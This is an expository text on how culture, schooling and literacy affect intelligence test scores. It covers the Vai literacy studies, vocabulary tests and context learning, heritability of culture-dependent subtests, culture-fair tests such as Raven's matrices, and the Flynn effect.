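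Cole and colleagues also found that traditional adults' answers to spoken logic problems depended on what the problems were about. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes an experiment in which Kpelle children had to learn which cards an examiner counted as correct. The rule might be based on colour, number or shape. Unschooled children learned more slowly than schoolchildren, who had good reason to suspect that there was a rule. The younger unschooled children may have memorised particular cards instead of looking for a rule such as "the red ones".

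### Reading without school among the Vai

Some psychologists thought reading was the part of schooling that affected how people reasoned. Patricia Greenfield compared schooled and unschooled Wolof children in Senegal and found that the schoolchildren switched more readily between ways of sorting pictures and could better explain their choices. She suggested that written language promotes abstract thought because it has to make sense without the writer present. But the two groups differed in schooling as well as literacy, so the comparison could not separate their effects.

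Sylvia Scribner and Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai, another people of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, and between 20 and 25% of Vai men could read and write it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. Scribner and Cole published the research in their 1981 book, *The Psychology of Literacy*.

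In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) describe giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those used to support claims that literacy improves thinking. People with more years of school did better. Men who could read the Vai script but had not been to school did no better on any of these tasks than people who could not read at all.

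Scribner and Cole then found that Vai readers used their script mostly to write letters, so they taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Readers of the script gave much fuller explanations than nonreaders, both in person and in a dictated letter. They usually began by stating what kind of game it was, just as a good Vai letter writer begins by telling the recipient what the letter is about.

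Reading the script also requires an unusual skill. The script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, which changes a word's meaning, so readers say strings of syllables aloud until they recognise words. In a listening test, advanced readers were better than everyone else at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time, but they had no advantage when the speaker paused only between words.

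| | School | Vai script |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and verbal reasoning | Better | No clear difference |
| Explaining a new game | Not the source of the gain | Much better |
| Understanding speech broken into syllables | Not the source of the gain | Better among advanced readers |

This is strong evidence against the idea that reading by itself makes people reason abstractly. It doesn't rule out larger effects where people read more varied things, since few Vai used their script for long arguments or textbooks. It also doesn't prove that school caused the better scores on sorting and reasoning, because the researchers did not decide who went to school. Some people who could neither read nor write also scored highly on every task, so neither literacy nor schooling was necessary for success.

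### New reasoning or new rules

Luria and Greenfield thought that education creates a capacity for abstract reasoning. Cole and Scribner favoured the view that people everywhere can reason abstractly, and that school gives them practice in treating one problem as an example of a type. School also teaches the rules of test questions. Pupils learn to accept the premises they are given, such as a statement about white bears, to ignore everything else, and to answer even when the questioner already knows the answer.

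Scribner recorded how people justified their answers to syllogisms. She called an answer "theoretic" if it relied on the stated premises and "empiric" if it relied on what the person knew or believed. In one of her problems, all Kpelle men are rice farmers and Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. When asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, a Kpelle man replied that he had never laid eyes on Mr Smith and could answer only if he knew him. This would be a careful answer if Mr Smith were a real stranger, and it is wrong only for someone who knows that he was invented for the question.

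The difference can affect scores greatly. Suppose a villager and a student are equally good at deduction, and each reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time after accepting the premises. The student accepts an examiner's premises 95% of the time and the villager 30% of the time, and a refusal counts as wrong. The student's chance of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and the villager's is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The test therefore lacks measurement invariance.

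The interviews support this interpretation for simple problems. Rakmat could see the category he declined to use, and the miller worked out the colour of the bears. But even if school only teaches people when to apply an ability, they can still benefit. The Kpelle students who organised a list without prompting remembered more of it, and a person who looks for a rule without being told to will solve some problems that others miss.

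More recent experiments suggest that unfamiliar rules of testing, at least in their simplest form, are not the whole explanation. Sirker describes a 2007 study in which Gustaf Haan and Michiel van Lambalgen tested 23 adults on literacy courses in Amsterdam and Rotterdam. They asked the adults to imagine putting two bottles of water and one of wine in a basket and to say how many bottles it held. Ninety-four percent of the answers were correct, so most of these adults were willing to reason about an imaginary basket. Another question used an invented word so that the adults could not rely on everyday knowledge. The researchers told them that all knufknufs have a rattler and that Molly is a knufknuf, then asked whether Molly has a rattler. Only 8% of the answers were correct, and 58% amounted to "I don't know".

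Invented content is also hard to keep free of associations. When Sirker and a colleague, Naskar, tried a similar problem in West Bengal, they made up a people called the Jounga, whose men all carry a stick, and named one of the men Narayan, which is also the name of a Hindu god. One man replied that Narayan had no stick, because he carries a discus, a mace and a lotus.

Haan and van Lambalgen concluded that their students were unfamiliar with this type of problem, not unable to reason. This is plausible because the basket question resembles everyday counting, whereas problems like the knufknuf question are found only in logic lessons. But the knufknuf question also requires applying a general rule to a single case, which is close to what Luria thought illiterate villagers had not learned to do with unfamiliar material. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by explaining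 a few such problems and then giving new ones. Adults who were only unfamiliar with the type of problem should improve within minutes, while those who lacked the reasoning should need much longer. Luria offered villagers this kind of help and watched how they used it, but he does not report in his memoir how quickly they learned.

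## Vocabulary as a measure of intelligence

Extra days at school improved Swedish conscripts' knowledge of synonyms but not their reasoning scores, which suggests that vocabulary tests measure education. But some of the psychologists who knew intelligence scales best rated vocabulary above every other task in them. They argued mainly that people's vocabulary scores correlate closely with their results on other mental tasks, and that people learn most words by working out the meanings for themselves.

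### Terman's hundred words

When Terman revised Binet's scale, he added a list of 100 words for children to define. He took the last word of every sixth column in a dictionary of about 18,000 words (Terman, 1916, *The Measurement of Intelligence*). Each word therefore stood for 180 in the dictionary, and a child who could define 30 of them had an estimated vocabulary of 30 × 180 = 5,400 words. The standard was 20 definitions for a mental age of eight, 30 for ten, 50 for fourteen and 65 for an average adult.

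An early account of the work, *The Binet-Simon Scale for Measuring Intelligence*, gives Laird and Lee's "Vest Pocket Dictionary" as the source of the words. A pocket dictionary was supposed to supply everyday concepts, so that the test would reveal intelligence "rather than accidents of technical education". The easy words, such as *orange*, *bonfire* and *puddle*, fit this aim better than the hard ones, which included *harpy*, *retroactive* and *theosophy*.

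Terman marked leniently, giving full credit to a child who said that an orange is "to eat", although answers of this kind had shocked Goddard at Ellis Island. When ten examiners separately marked the definitions of 25 people, their scores differed by fewer than three words on average. When 75 people were tested on five different lists of the same kind, two estimates of the same person's vocabulary typically differed by less than 5%.

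Terman thought the vocabulary test was probably worth more than any three others in the scale. His *The Intelligence of School Children* (1919) gives the main figures from a paper he published with S. C. Kohs and others in 1918. Among 631 schoolchildren, the number of words a child could define correlated 0.91 with mental age on the whole scale. The test took about ten minutes, and its estimate of mental age was within nine and a half months of the whole-scale result for half the children, but more than two years off for one in ten. For a ten-year-old, an error of nine and a half months is about 8 IQ points.

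The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Vocabulary was itself one of the tests at six levels of the scale, and many of the others, such as finding rhymes and defining abstract words, also depended on language. The sample also seems to have mixed children of very different ages, since Terman gives typical vocabularies for mental ages from 7 to 19. Older children know more words and also have higher mental ages, so the two would rise together even if they had little connection among children of the same age. Suppose that vocabulary and mental age each correlated 0.8 with actual age. The correlation among children of one age would then be

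(0.91 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75

which is still high.

Terman expected readers to object that vocabulary depends on the home, and he answered with two cases. One was a professor's 14-year-old son, whom he classed as feeble-minded. The boy had a mental age of 11 on the full scale and a vocabulary typical of 11 years and 4 months, so growing up in an educated home had apparently put his vocabulary only four months ahead of his general level. The other boy, also 14, had Portuguese parents who spoke only broken English. His mental age was 18 and a half, and he could define 70 words, as many as a typical first-year college student.

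Terman concluded that the second boy's vocabulary had kept pace with his intelligence. In Terman's own table, however, 70 words is typical of a mental age of about 17 and a half, so the boy's vocabulary was roughly a year behind his mental age. The lag is small, but he was the brightest child from a Portuguese family whom Terman's group had tested, so his case cannot show how an ordinary child in such a home would do.

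Later tests gave Terman better support. In the Wechsler scales, vocabulary's loading on the general factor (g) is usually about 0.8, so it shares about 64% (0.8²) of its variance with g. Few subtests have a higher loading. Six of the eleven subtests in the original adult scale were verbal, so a critic could say that verbal subtests helped to define the factor that vocabulary was then found to measure. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, also examined a wider set of 42 tests taken by 126 pairs of adult twins. Vocabulary was again among the tests most closely related to g. People with good vocabularies therefore tend to do well on very different tasks too, whatever the reason.

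### Learning words from context

Miller and Gildea, in *How Children Learn Words*, estimate that children learn more than ten new words a day, or over 3,600 a year, for many years after they begin to talk. Teachers cannot explain nearly that many words, and children do not memorise dictionary entries. *Contextual Vocabulary Acquisition*, a research proposal on how readers deal with unknown words, draws the usual conclusion that people must pick up most of their vocabulary as a by-product of reading and listening.

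Children usually have to infer a new word's meaning from the words around it rather than learn it by rote. In *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen defended vocabulary tests on the grounds that this inference is the same kind of reasoning that other intelligence tests require. He argued that vocabulary therefore depends mostly on how well a person infers meanings, and much less on exposure to words.

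In 1983 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Janet Powell described in more detail how people learn words from context. Suppose a girl who has never seen the word *becalmed* reads, "The ship lay becalmed for nine days, and the crew drank the last of the water before a breeze carried them home." She can infer from the nine days that the condition lasts, and from the breeze what ended it, and she may recognise *calm* inside the word. If she puts these clues together, she learns the word without help. Another child may read the same sentence and remember only that something happened to a ship. Sternberg and Powell listed the kinds of clue a passage can offer, including time, place, cause, use and the class a thing belongs to. They also listed conditions that affect how easily a reader can use the clues, such as how often the word recurs and how many other unfamiliar words surround it.

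On this view, a vocabulary test measures the results of thousands of small acts of reasoning that took place years earlier. This would explain why vocabulary scores correlate so well with scores on tasks that require a great deal of reasoning, even though the test itself requires almost none.

Children do learn words from context when they read, but psychologists are less sure which clues they use. Nagy and colleagues trace the belief in learning from context back to St Augustine, but remark that strong experimental support had been hard to find. They then tested schoolchildren on unfamiliar words in texts suited to their grade. Diakidoy and Anderson later reanalysed the results and found that Sternberg and Powell's list of clues was a less consistent predictor of which words children learned than an older list from 1966.

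Jensen's argument is a special case of Cattell's investment theory. Cattell held that people invest their fluid ability in learning, and that crystallised ability is the return. Two pupils who have the same lessons and read the same books will learn different amounts because one understands more of the material. Cattell also accepted that crystallised ability depends on other things, including education. It should therefore be a good guide to fluid ability among people with similar opportunities, but a poor one when their opportunities are very different.

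### Words met and words inferred

A simple equation shows why opportunity matters so much:

words known = new words met × share inferred

If everyone meets 4,000 new words, a person who infers the meaning of 40% of them learns 1,600, and a person who infers 20% learns 800. With equal exposure, a vocabulary test ranks people exactly by how well they infer meanings, as Jensen wanted.

Now suppose Elena meets 2,000 new words and infers the meanings of 40% of them, while Paul meets 4,000 and infers 20%. Each learns 800 words, so they get the same score. An examiner cannot tell from the score that Elena is twice as good at inference or that Paul has had twice the exposure.

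How well vocabulary measures inference in a whole population depends on how much people differ in exposure. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(words known) = log(words met) + log(share inferred)

If inference and exposure vary equally and are uncorrelated, vocabulary correlates 1/√2, or 0.71, with inference. If the standard deviation of exposure is half that of inference, the correlation rises to 0.89. A vocabulary test can therefore measure reasoning much better in a town where all the children hear and read much the same English than in one where they don't.

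Exposure to words seems to vary in ways that reasoning ability cannot explain. *Does reading make you smarter?*, a review of research on literacy, reports that people who read more have larger vocabularies and more general knowledge, even after controlling for abstract reasoning on tests such as Raven's matrices, which consist of patterns to complete. Keen readers may have some gift for language that a pattern test misses, but the correlation is what one would expect if meeting more words itself enlarged people's vocabularies.

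The equation also makes the inference argument look stronger than it is, because the share of words inferred depends on more than reasoning. A reader who knows every word in the sentence about the ship except *becalmed* has several clues to its meaning, but one who also doesn't know *crew* and *breeze* has hardly any. Children who have met few words therefore infer a smaller share of the next ones, however well they reason, and the disadvantage builds up over the years. Binet's explanation that rich children were ahead in language because of the talk they heard at home would fit this account.

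### Sánchez and the Spanish-speaking pupils of New Mexico

Terman wrote that his vocabulary test was "of course unreliable" for children whose home language was not English. American schools nevertheless gave such children intelligence tests in English and often treated the results as measures of ability. The educational researcher and civil rights campaigner George Sánchez attacked the practice in a series of papers in the early 1930s.

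In one paper, Sánchez compared the words a child needed for the Stanford-Binet with the basal vocabulary, the list of English words that New Mexico's schools set out to teach Spanish-speaking beginners. He found that the test required words that were not on the list, so a pupil could learn every English word the school had planned to teach and still fail. Sánchez argued that a test is valid for a child only if its items are as familiar to that child as to the children in the reference group. He also gave Spanish-speaking pupils the same tests more than once and found that their scores rose, as one would expect if unfamiliarity had held them back, though practice alone usually raises scores somewhat.

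In the equation's terms, Sánchez's pupils had met few English words, so the examiner could learn very little from a low score about the share they could infer. Cárdenas (1995) adds that a test of English words gives a Spanish-speaking child no credit for the Spanish words she knows. A girl who has worked out the meanings of 3,000 Spanish words and 1,000 English ones has made 4,000 inferences, but the test samples only from the 1,000 in English.

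Translation does not always solve the problem. In 1954, Keston and Jimenez gave 50 Spanish-speaking fourth-graders one form of the Stanford-Binet in English and another in Spanish a month later. Their average IQ was 86 in English and 72 in Spanish. The children had presumably learned much of their school vocabulary only in English, and some of the Spanish may have been unfamiliar because a professor in Madrid had translated the test. Each test measured only part of what they had learned across the two languages.

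In 1961, long before he defended vocabulary tests, Jensen compared Mexican-American and Anglo-American children who had scored high or low on a standard IQ test. He had them learn new things, such as the order of a series of objects. Among the Anglo-American children, high scorers learned much faster than low scorers. Among the Mexican-American children, high and low scorers learned at about the same rate, even though their average IQs were 34 points apart. The tasks tested memory more than inference, so the results do not prove that the low-scoring Mexican-American children were equally good at working out meanings, but they show that the same IQ could mean different things in the two populations.

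Research on bilingual children suggests the same. Haugen (1956) reports that children who had mixed with English speakers before starting school showed no serious language handicap, and that bilingual children did as well as monolingual ones when researchers matched them for mental age or knowledge of English. Matching for mental age proves little, because it removes the disputed difference before the comparison. Matching for knowledge of English is more informative. At least one study of kindergarten children, *Failures due to Language Deficiency*, used Terman's word list only to find out how much English the children knew, which is a more defensible use than measuring intelligence.

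Defenders of vocabulary tests can reply that people partly choose how many words they are exposed to. A child who understands books easily is likely to enjoy them, borrow more of them and look for friends who talk about them, so exposure reflects ability as well as opportunity. If the number of words met and the share inferred correlate 0.5 instead of 0 in the example with logarithms, the correlation between vocabulary and inference rises from 0.71 to 0.87. Vocabulary can therefore still be used as a sign of intelligence even though readers have larger vocabularies, provided that everyone could have read as much as they liked.

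The reply works for two teenagers with access to the same library, but not for Sánchez's pupils, who did not choose the language spoken in their homes or the length of the state's word list. It hardly works for any four-year-old.

### Why culture-dependent tests can be highly heritable

If people choose much of their exposure, and genes influence the choice, vocabulary could depend heavily on both culture and genes. Kan and colleagues looked for this pattern in 23 twin studies, in which a total of 7,852 people took Wechsler's scales for children or adults.

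Heritability is the proportion of the differences among people in a particular population that is associated with their genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. The simplest method is to double the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' vocabulary scores correlate 0.8 and fraternal twins' scores correlate 0.5, the estimated heritability is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6.

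Kan and colleagues measured how much each subtest depended on culture by the proportion of its items that test publishers had changed when adapting the scale for 13 countries. The publishers had changed 35% of the vocabulary items, 22% of the general information items, 15% for comprehension, 9% for similarities and 8% for arithmetic, but no more than 3% of the items in any of the other six subtests.

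| Correlation across subtests | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural load with share of variance due to g | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Cultural load with heritability | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The subtests that depended most on culture were also the most closely related to g, and among adults they tended to be the most heritable. Among children, the association between cultural dependence and heritability was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In one study that followed the same twins from early childhood into young adulthood, the heritability of verbal IQ rose from 0.46 to 0.84, while that of nonverbal IQ rose only from 0.64 to 0.74.

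This is a problem for the view that verbal tests measure schooling and nonverbal tests measure inborn intelligence, since verbal tests should then be less heritable. It is also a problem for the simplest version of investment theory. If vocabulary is fluid ability plus the effects of different schools and homes, those effects should dilute the genetic influence. Vocabulary might be nearly as heritable as matrix puzzles where everyone has similar opportunities, but it should not be more heritable.

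Kan and colleagues prefer an explanation in which genes and surroundings reinforce each other. People who learn easily find their way to more demanding schools, books and jobs, which teach them more of what their society values, and especially more words and facts. An invented case shows how this raises heritability. Let a puzzle score be the sum of inherited ability and chance influences, each with a variance of 1. Genes then account for 1/2, or 50%, of the differences. Let a vocabulary score have the same two ingredients plus the effect of reading, and suppose that people read in proportion to their ability, so that reading adds half as much again to the effect of ability:

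vocabulary = ability + 0.5 × ability + chance = 1.5 × ability + chance

The variance due to ability is now 1.5² = 2.25, and genes appear to account for 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of the differences. The extra 19 percentage points come from books, but a twin study counts those points as genetic because identical twins have the same ability and so read the same amount. If nobody had any books, the figure would fall back to 50%.

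The twin data cannot show that this explanation is right. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that learning words may demand more intelligence than solving puzzles does, in which case vocabulary would depend more on g and be more heritable as a result. Jensen's account of inference would lead naturally to that view. Kan and colleagues found the pattern both in Wechsler's subtests and in the wider set of 42 tests, where they classed a test as culture-dependent if it relied on language, school skills or prior information. But a correlation of 0.40 leaves many exceptions, and counting changed items is an imperfect measure of cultural influence. Publishers have to change words when they translate a test and can leave wooden blocks as they are, even though children may differ greatly in their experience of building patterns with blocks.

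Kaufman (2013), in *The Heritability of Intelligence*, goes further, suggesting that heritability in Western societies is more likely to show how much culture influences a test than how much genes do. A moderate correlation does not support so strong a claim. It is safer to conclude that highly heritable scores can still reflect culture, and that a test can depend heavily on culture without measuring only what people were taught.

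These figures for heritability within a group do not explain why one group scores higher than another. Kaufman cites data from Kan's doctoral thesis in which the differences between black and white Americans are largest on the most culture-dependent subtests. Readers might take this as evidence of a genetic gap if they knew only that these subtests are highly heritable, or of unequal exposure if they knew only that the subtests depend on culture.

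The heritability of vocabulary cannot show whether a gap between groups reflects education or intelligence. Suppose that everyone in one group meets 4,000 new words and everyone in another meets 2,000. Suppose also that people in both groups infer the meanings of between 20% and 40% of the words they meet, with an average of 30%, and that this ability is entirely inherited. Heritability is then 100% within each group. Yet the first group knows 1,200 of the words on average and the second knows 600, and the whole gap comes from the number of words they met.

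## Tests designed to do without language and culture

If two groups have been exposed to different numbers of words, psychologists can try to keep that difference from affecting their scores by using a test without words. Knox had done this with wooden puzzles at Ellis Island, and the army with its Beta test. From the 1930s on, psychologists built wordless tests with the broader aim of measuring reasoning equally well in people of any schooling or culture.

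### Raven's matrices

The British psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. He had studied under Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor and thought it involved "the eduction of relations", or working out how things are connected. Each item in the adult test is a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing, and the test taker chooses the piece that completes it from eight options.

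Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, found that five kinds of rule govern almost all the items in the version for able adults. An invented item can be solved with three of them:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | White circle, 1 dot | White square, 2 dots | White triangle, 3 dots |
| Row 2 | Grey square, 2 dots | Grey triangle, 3 dots | Grey circle, 4 dots |
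| Row 3 | Black triangle, 3 dots | Black circle, 4 dots | ? |

- Shade follows the rule "constant in a row". It changes from row to row but not within one, so the missing shape is black.
- The dots follow a "quantitative pairwise progression". Their number rises by one at each step, so the missing cell has five.
- The shapes follow a "distribution of three values". Every row has one circle, one square and one triangle, and the last row still lacks a square.

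The answer is a black square with five dots. Some wrong options in such items fit only part of the pattern. For example, a black square with four dots would tempt someone who had worked out the shade and shape but not the number of dots.

The fourth rule is addition or subtraction. A vertical line in the first cell and a horizontal line in the second might combine into a cross in the third. The fifth rule is a "distribution of two values", in which an element such as a star appears in only two of the three cells in each row.

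Carpenter and her colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud as they worked. All of them compared cells in pairs and found one rule at a time. Items with more rules were harder, and the number of rules, not counting constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates. The best students were better at finding abstract rules and keeping track of unfinished steps.

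In another experiment, 45 students learned a method for moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which requires remembering a series of intermediate goals. Their errors on this puzzle correlated 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test. This is good evidence that the test measures something broader than skill with patterns, at least among American college students, who have had long practice with diagrams and tests.

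### Cattell's change of name

Raymond Cattell published what he called a "culture-free" test in 1940. It relied on shapes, and its later editions have four kinds of item: continuing a series, finding the odd one out, completing a matrix and matching a condition. In the last kind, a dot might lie inside a circle but outside a square, and the test taker looks for another drawing where a dot could be placed the same way.

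Cattell developed his distinction between fluid and crystallised ability at about the same time. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses letters to show that Cattell took over and renamed two kinds of intelligence that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had described as A and B. Hebb's intelligence A was inborn potential, which Hebb thought no test could measure directly. Cattell was more hopeful about measuring fluid ability.

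He later changed his test's name from "culture-free" to "culture-fair". The old name implies that upbringing has no effect on the score, while the new one implies only that the material is about equally familiar, or equally strange, to the people an examiner compares. That claim is easier to defend, but examiners have to show it again for each new pair of groups.

### Drawings, cartoons and social class

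In 1926 the American psychologist Florence Goodenough published a test in which a child draws a man. The examiner gives points for details such as a neck or the right number of fingers, and ignores artistic merit. The test needs almost no language, so psychologists used it to compare children from many societies. But children learn to draw from the people around them. In 1942 Wayne Dennis reported that Hopi boys in Arizona scored well above Hopi girls, and he linked this to most Hopi artists being men.

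Goodenough and Dale Harris reviewed the research on children's drawings in 1950 and called the search for a culture-free test "illusory". They no longer accepted that a test suits all groups just because it doesn't use words. Even so, Dallas Baptist University's *Performance and Culture-Fair Tests* still includes Goodenough's drawing test alongside Raven's matrices.

Kenneth Eells and Allison Davis of the University of Chicago, with colleagues, compared how children from richer and poorer homes answered each question in widely used group tests (*Intelligence and Cultural Differences*, 1951). The gaps tended to be largest on items with bookish words and smaller on items with pictures or everyday words. One item read, "A symphony is to a composer as a book is to what?" A child who has never heard of a symphony can't use the comparison, even if she knows that authors write books.

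According to Caporale (1955), in *Intelligence of Elementary Level Children of Differing Socio-Economic Status*, Davis and Eells spent years building a test meant to minimise the importance of cultural background, which came out in 1953. Children knew it as the Davis-Eells Games. The examiner read the questions aloud, so the children did no reading. They looked at cartoons of everyday problems and chose, for example, the best way to do a job.

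Children from well-off homes still scored higher than children from poor homes on the Davis-Eells Games. *A comparison of Davis-Eells and Kuhlmann-Finch scores of children* compares the scores of 194 children from well-off homes and 200 from poor homes in three cities, who took both the Games and an ordinary group test. The results did not support the claim that the items in the Games were fairer. Schools soon lost interest in the Games.

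Davis and his colleagues had assumed that rich and poor children hardly differ in inborn ability, so they expected a fair test to show almost no gap. After the comparison in three cities, its writers questioned that assumption. But the remaining gap does not show whether the assumption was wrong. Poor children may have had less inborn ability on average, their schooling and health may have held back their reasoning itself, or the Games may still have favoured children who were used to answering adults' questions. In Britain, John Macdonald called the link between social class and test scores one of the best documented facts in mental testing, but found that psychologists still agreed very little about what it meant.

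### Items that judges called cultural

If cultural content causes gaps between groups, the gaps should be smaller on items with less of it. Around 1950 Frank McGurk tested this prediction on Black and white American high-school students. He asked a panel of judges to sort items from existing tests by how much they depended on culture, then compared the gap on the "most cultural" items with the gap on equally difficult "least cultural" ones. The gap was larger on the least cultural items.

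Jensen, who reanalysed the data with McGurk in the 1980s, thought the gap depended on how much reasoning an item required, not on its cultural content. A person who knows the fact an item tests often needs little reasoning to answer it. Jensen had already argued in *Bias in Mental Testing* that the main tests were not biased against American-born, English-speaking minorities. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Jensen (1987) added that a panel commissioned by the National Academy of Sciences had reached the same main conclusions, and that most experts in a large survey essentially agreed. Their agreement was about bias in the tests, which is a separate question from what causes the gap.

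McGurk's result is strong evidence against the view that the gap follows the obvious cultural content of the questions. It is weaker evidence against the broader view that culture affects scores, because it relies on the judges, and people are poor at spotting biased items. Critics of the Wechsler scale for children often complained about a question on what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight, yet Black children found it easier relative to other items than white children did. Jensen used this example against the critics, but it also counts against McGurk's panel, because picking out unbiased items requires the same judgment.

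Kan counted the items that publishers changed for other countries. By that measure, the gap is largest on the most culture-dependent subtests, which supports the opposite conclusion. Neither measure can settle the question, because both detect unfamiliar words and facts more easily than unfamiliar ways of working.

### What a wordless item still requires

The invented item above contains no words, but solving it takes several learned habits. Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, examines where culture could affect each step in solving Raven's matrices.

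The test taker first has to treat the grid as an ordered set of pictures, which is easier for someone who has read comics or tables. People usually scan it from left to right. A reader of Arabic who starts from the right can still solve the invented item, but will see the dots decrease and reach the empty cell at the start of the last row. The solver must then separate the dots from the shapes and see shade, shape and number as different properties. Finally, the solver has to remember all this, and naming the figures helps. Carpenter and her colleagues recorded students saying things like "diamond, square, triangle" as they worked, and the students first tried to match figures that had the same name. Another researcher filmed children in Central Africa during the test, and they muttered to themselves, most of them in a mixture of English and their own language.

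Some people find wordless tests harder than verbal ones. In Uganda, student nurses and technical students approached verbal tests much as English students did, but had great difficulty copying patterns with coloured blocks. Aruaco people in Colombia completed verbal tests, but several could not draw or arrange blocks at all. Familiar materials can make wordless tests easier. Zambian children, who often make models out of wire, copied shapes in wire better than English children did.

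Most of these examples come from block and drawing tests, where people have to make something. In Raven's test they only choose an answer. Teenagers in Ghana who struggled with blocks came fairly close to an English group on the matrices after a lot of practice. Gonthier shows many ways culture could affect answers to a matrix item, but often has no figures for how many points people lose as a result. He argues that milder versions of the same difficulties affect poorly schooled children in Western countries, which is likely but harder to demonstrate.

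Even suitable test items can give misleading IQs if the norms come from children unlike those being tested. Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026), in *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, scored 1,752 pupils aged 8 to 11 against the existing Indian norms for the children's version of Raven's test. By those norms, 78.5% of the pupils scored in the bottom tenth, with IQs of 80 or lower. The norms came from only 338 children, all at private schools, and 94% of their parents had a diploma or degree. About two thirds of Indian pupils attend government schools.

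Vogelzang and her colleagues calculated new norms from the government-school pupils' scores. A teacher can now see whether a child is unusual among similar classmates, instead of learning that nearly everyone in the class appears backward. The new norms do not remove the gap in correct answers between the two kinds of school and cannot explain it.

### The Flynn effect

The strongest evidence that matrix tests are not culture-free came from comparing people from the same country at different dates. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that average IQ scores had been rising in many countries. Test publishers had hidden the rise by resetting the average to 100 with each new edition. When the same people take an old edition and a new one, they usually score higher on the old one, because they are compared with an earlier generation.

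IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade on average, with gains of three to four points in fluid ability and two in crystallised ability, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025). Some gains were much larger. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's matrices between 1952 and 1982. By 1982 norms, the average conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80, implausibly low for young men who were running farms, shops and workshops.

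A population's genes do not change nearly enough in 30 years to produce such gains, so the cause must be mostly environmental. The gains are hard to reconcile with the view that vocabulary measures education and matrices measure intelligence apart from education. On that view, vocabulary scores should have risen a great deal and matrix scores very little, because children spent more and more years at school during the twentieth century.

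Better food and fewer childhood diseases may well have raised matrices scores by improving reasoning directly, and gains of that kind would not show that the matrices depend on culture. But if people had become better at reasoning in general, they should also have inferred the meanings of more words, and vocabulary scores should have risen along with matrices scores.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, examined the Wechsler scores of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. Full-scale IQ rose by about three points with each later decade of birth. All but three of the 11 subtests (vocabulary, digit span and picture completion) showed a significant gain when the researchers compared either birth dates or test editions.

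The size of the gains did not depend simply on whether a subtest used words or pictures. Analysis by date of birth showed almost equal gains on the verbal and performance halves of the test, though comparing editions showed larger performance gains at most ages. On Similarities, a verbal subtest in which a child explains how two things are alike, the comparison of editions implied a gain of almost 18 points at age eight over the whole period.

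Flynn's explanation fits this mixed pattern. He argued that modern schooling and work taught people to classify things by abstract properties, reason logically and take hypothetical questions seriously, habits he called "scientific spectacles". Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a child today will probably say that both are mammals. The older answer resembles that of Rakmat, the Uzbek peasant who put the log with the saw. *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories* (Fuchs, 2025) says that Flynn at first doubted that the gains reflected intelligence at all, but later accepted them as real improvements in particular skills.

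People's answers to Raven's items support part of this account. People born around 1940 were worse than those born around 1990 at matching elements that had only an abstract role in common. But among people with the same total score, the older generation had worked out more of the rules, so the same total meant something different in each generation.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), looked for such changes in meaning in five intelligence tests. If only the underlying ability had increased, measurement invariance should hold between generations, and the increase should explain the gains on the subtests. The gains did not fit this pattern. The researchers concluded that the gains were not just increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure, so an examiner cannot treat a ten-point rise between generations as an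 equal rise in intelligence.

They also warned against applying this result to other comparisons. Measurement invariance had generally been better supported between Black and white Americans than between generations. The Flynn effect shows that environment can produce large gaps on wordless tests, but not that the same influences produced any other gap.

Some psychologists call the gains "hollow" because their sizes do not match the subtests' loadings on the general factor. Giangrande and colleagues found the same mismatch but rejected the label. Psychologists don't call the damage from iodine deficiency or brain injury hollow, though both lower some scores more than the subtests' loadings would predict.

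### Are scores still rising?

Since the 1990s the trend in scores has depended on the country and the test. Fuchs reports that scores in Norway began to fall after 1995, and that young men tested by the Danish military lost about three points a decade around the turn of the century. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, attributed a reported French decline to tests that depended on cultural knowledge. Questions that were easy for one generation can become obscure to the next, so scores may fall without any loss of ability. Once researchers allowed for this, the French trend was upward.

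Fuchs compared four representative samples of German speakers, 1,223 people in all, who took Raven's test between 2001 and 2024. Unlike the tests that Wicherts and his colleagues examined, Raven's test passed the check for measurement invariance. Scores did not change until 2011 and then rose, for a total gain of about nine points, or four a decade. Between some samples, scores rose by as much as 11 points a decade, so the samples probably differed in other ways too. In a separate study of reasoning with figures, mostly in Austria and Germany, scores fell by almost five points a decade from 2012 to 2022.

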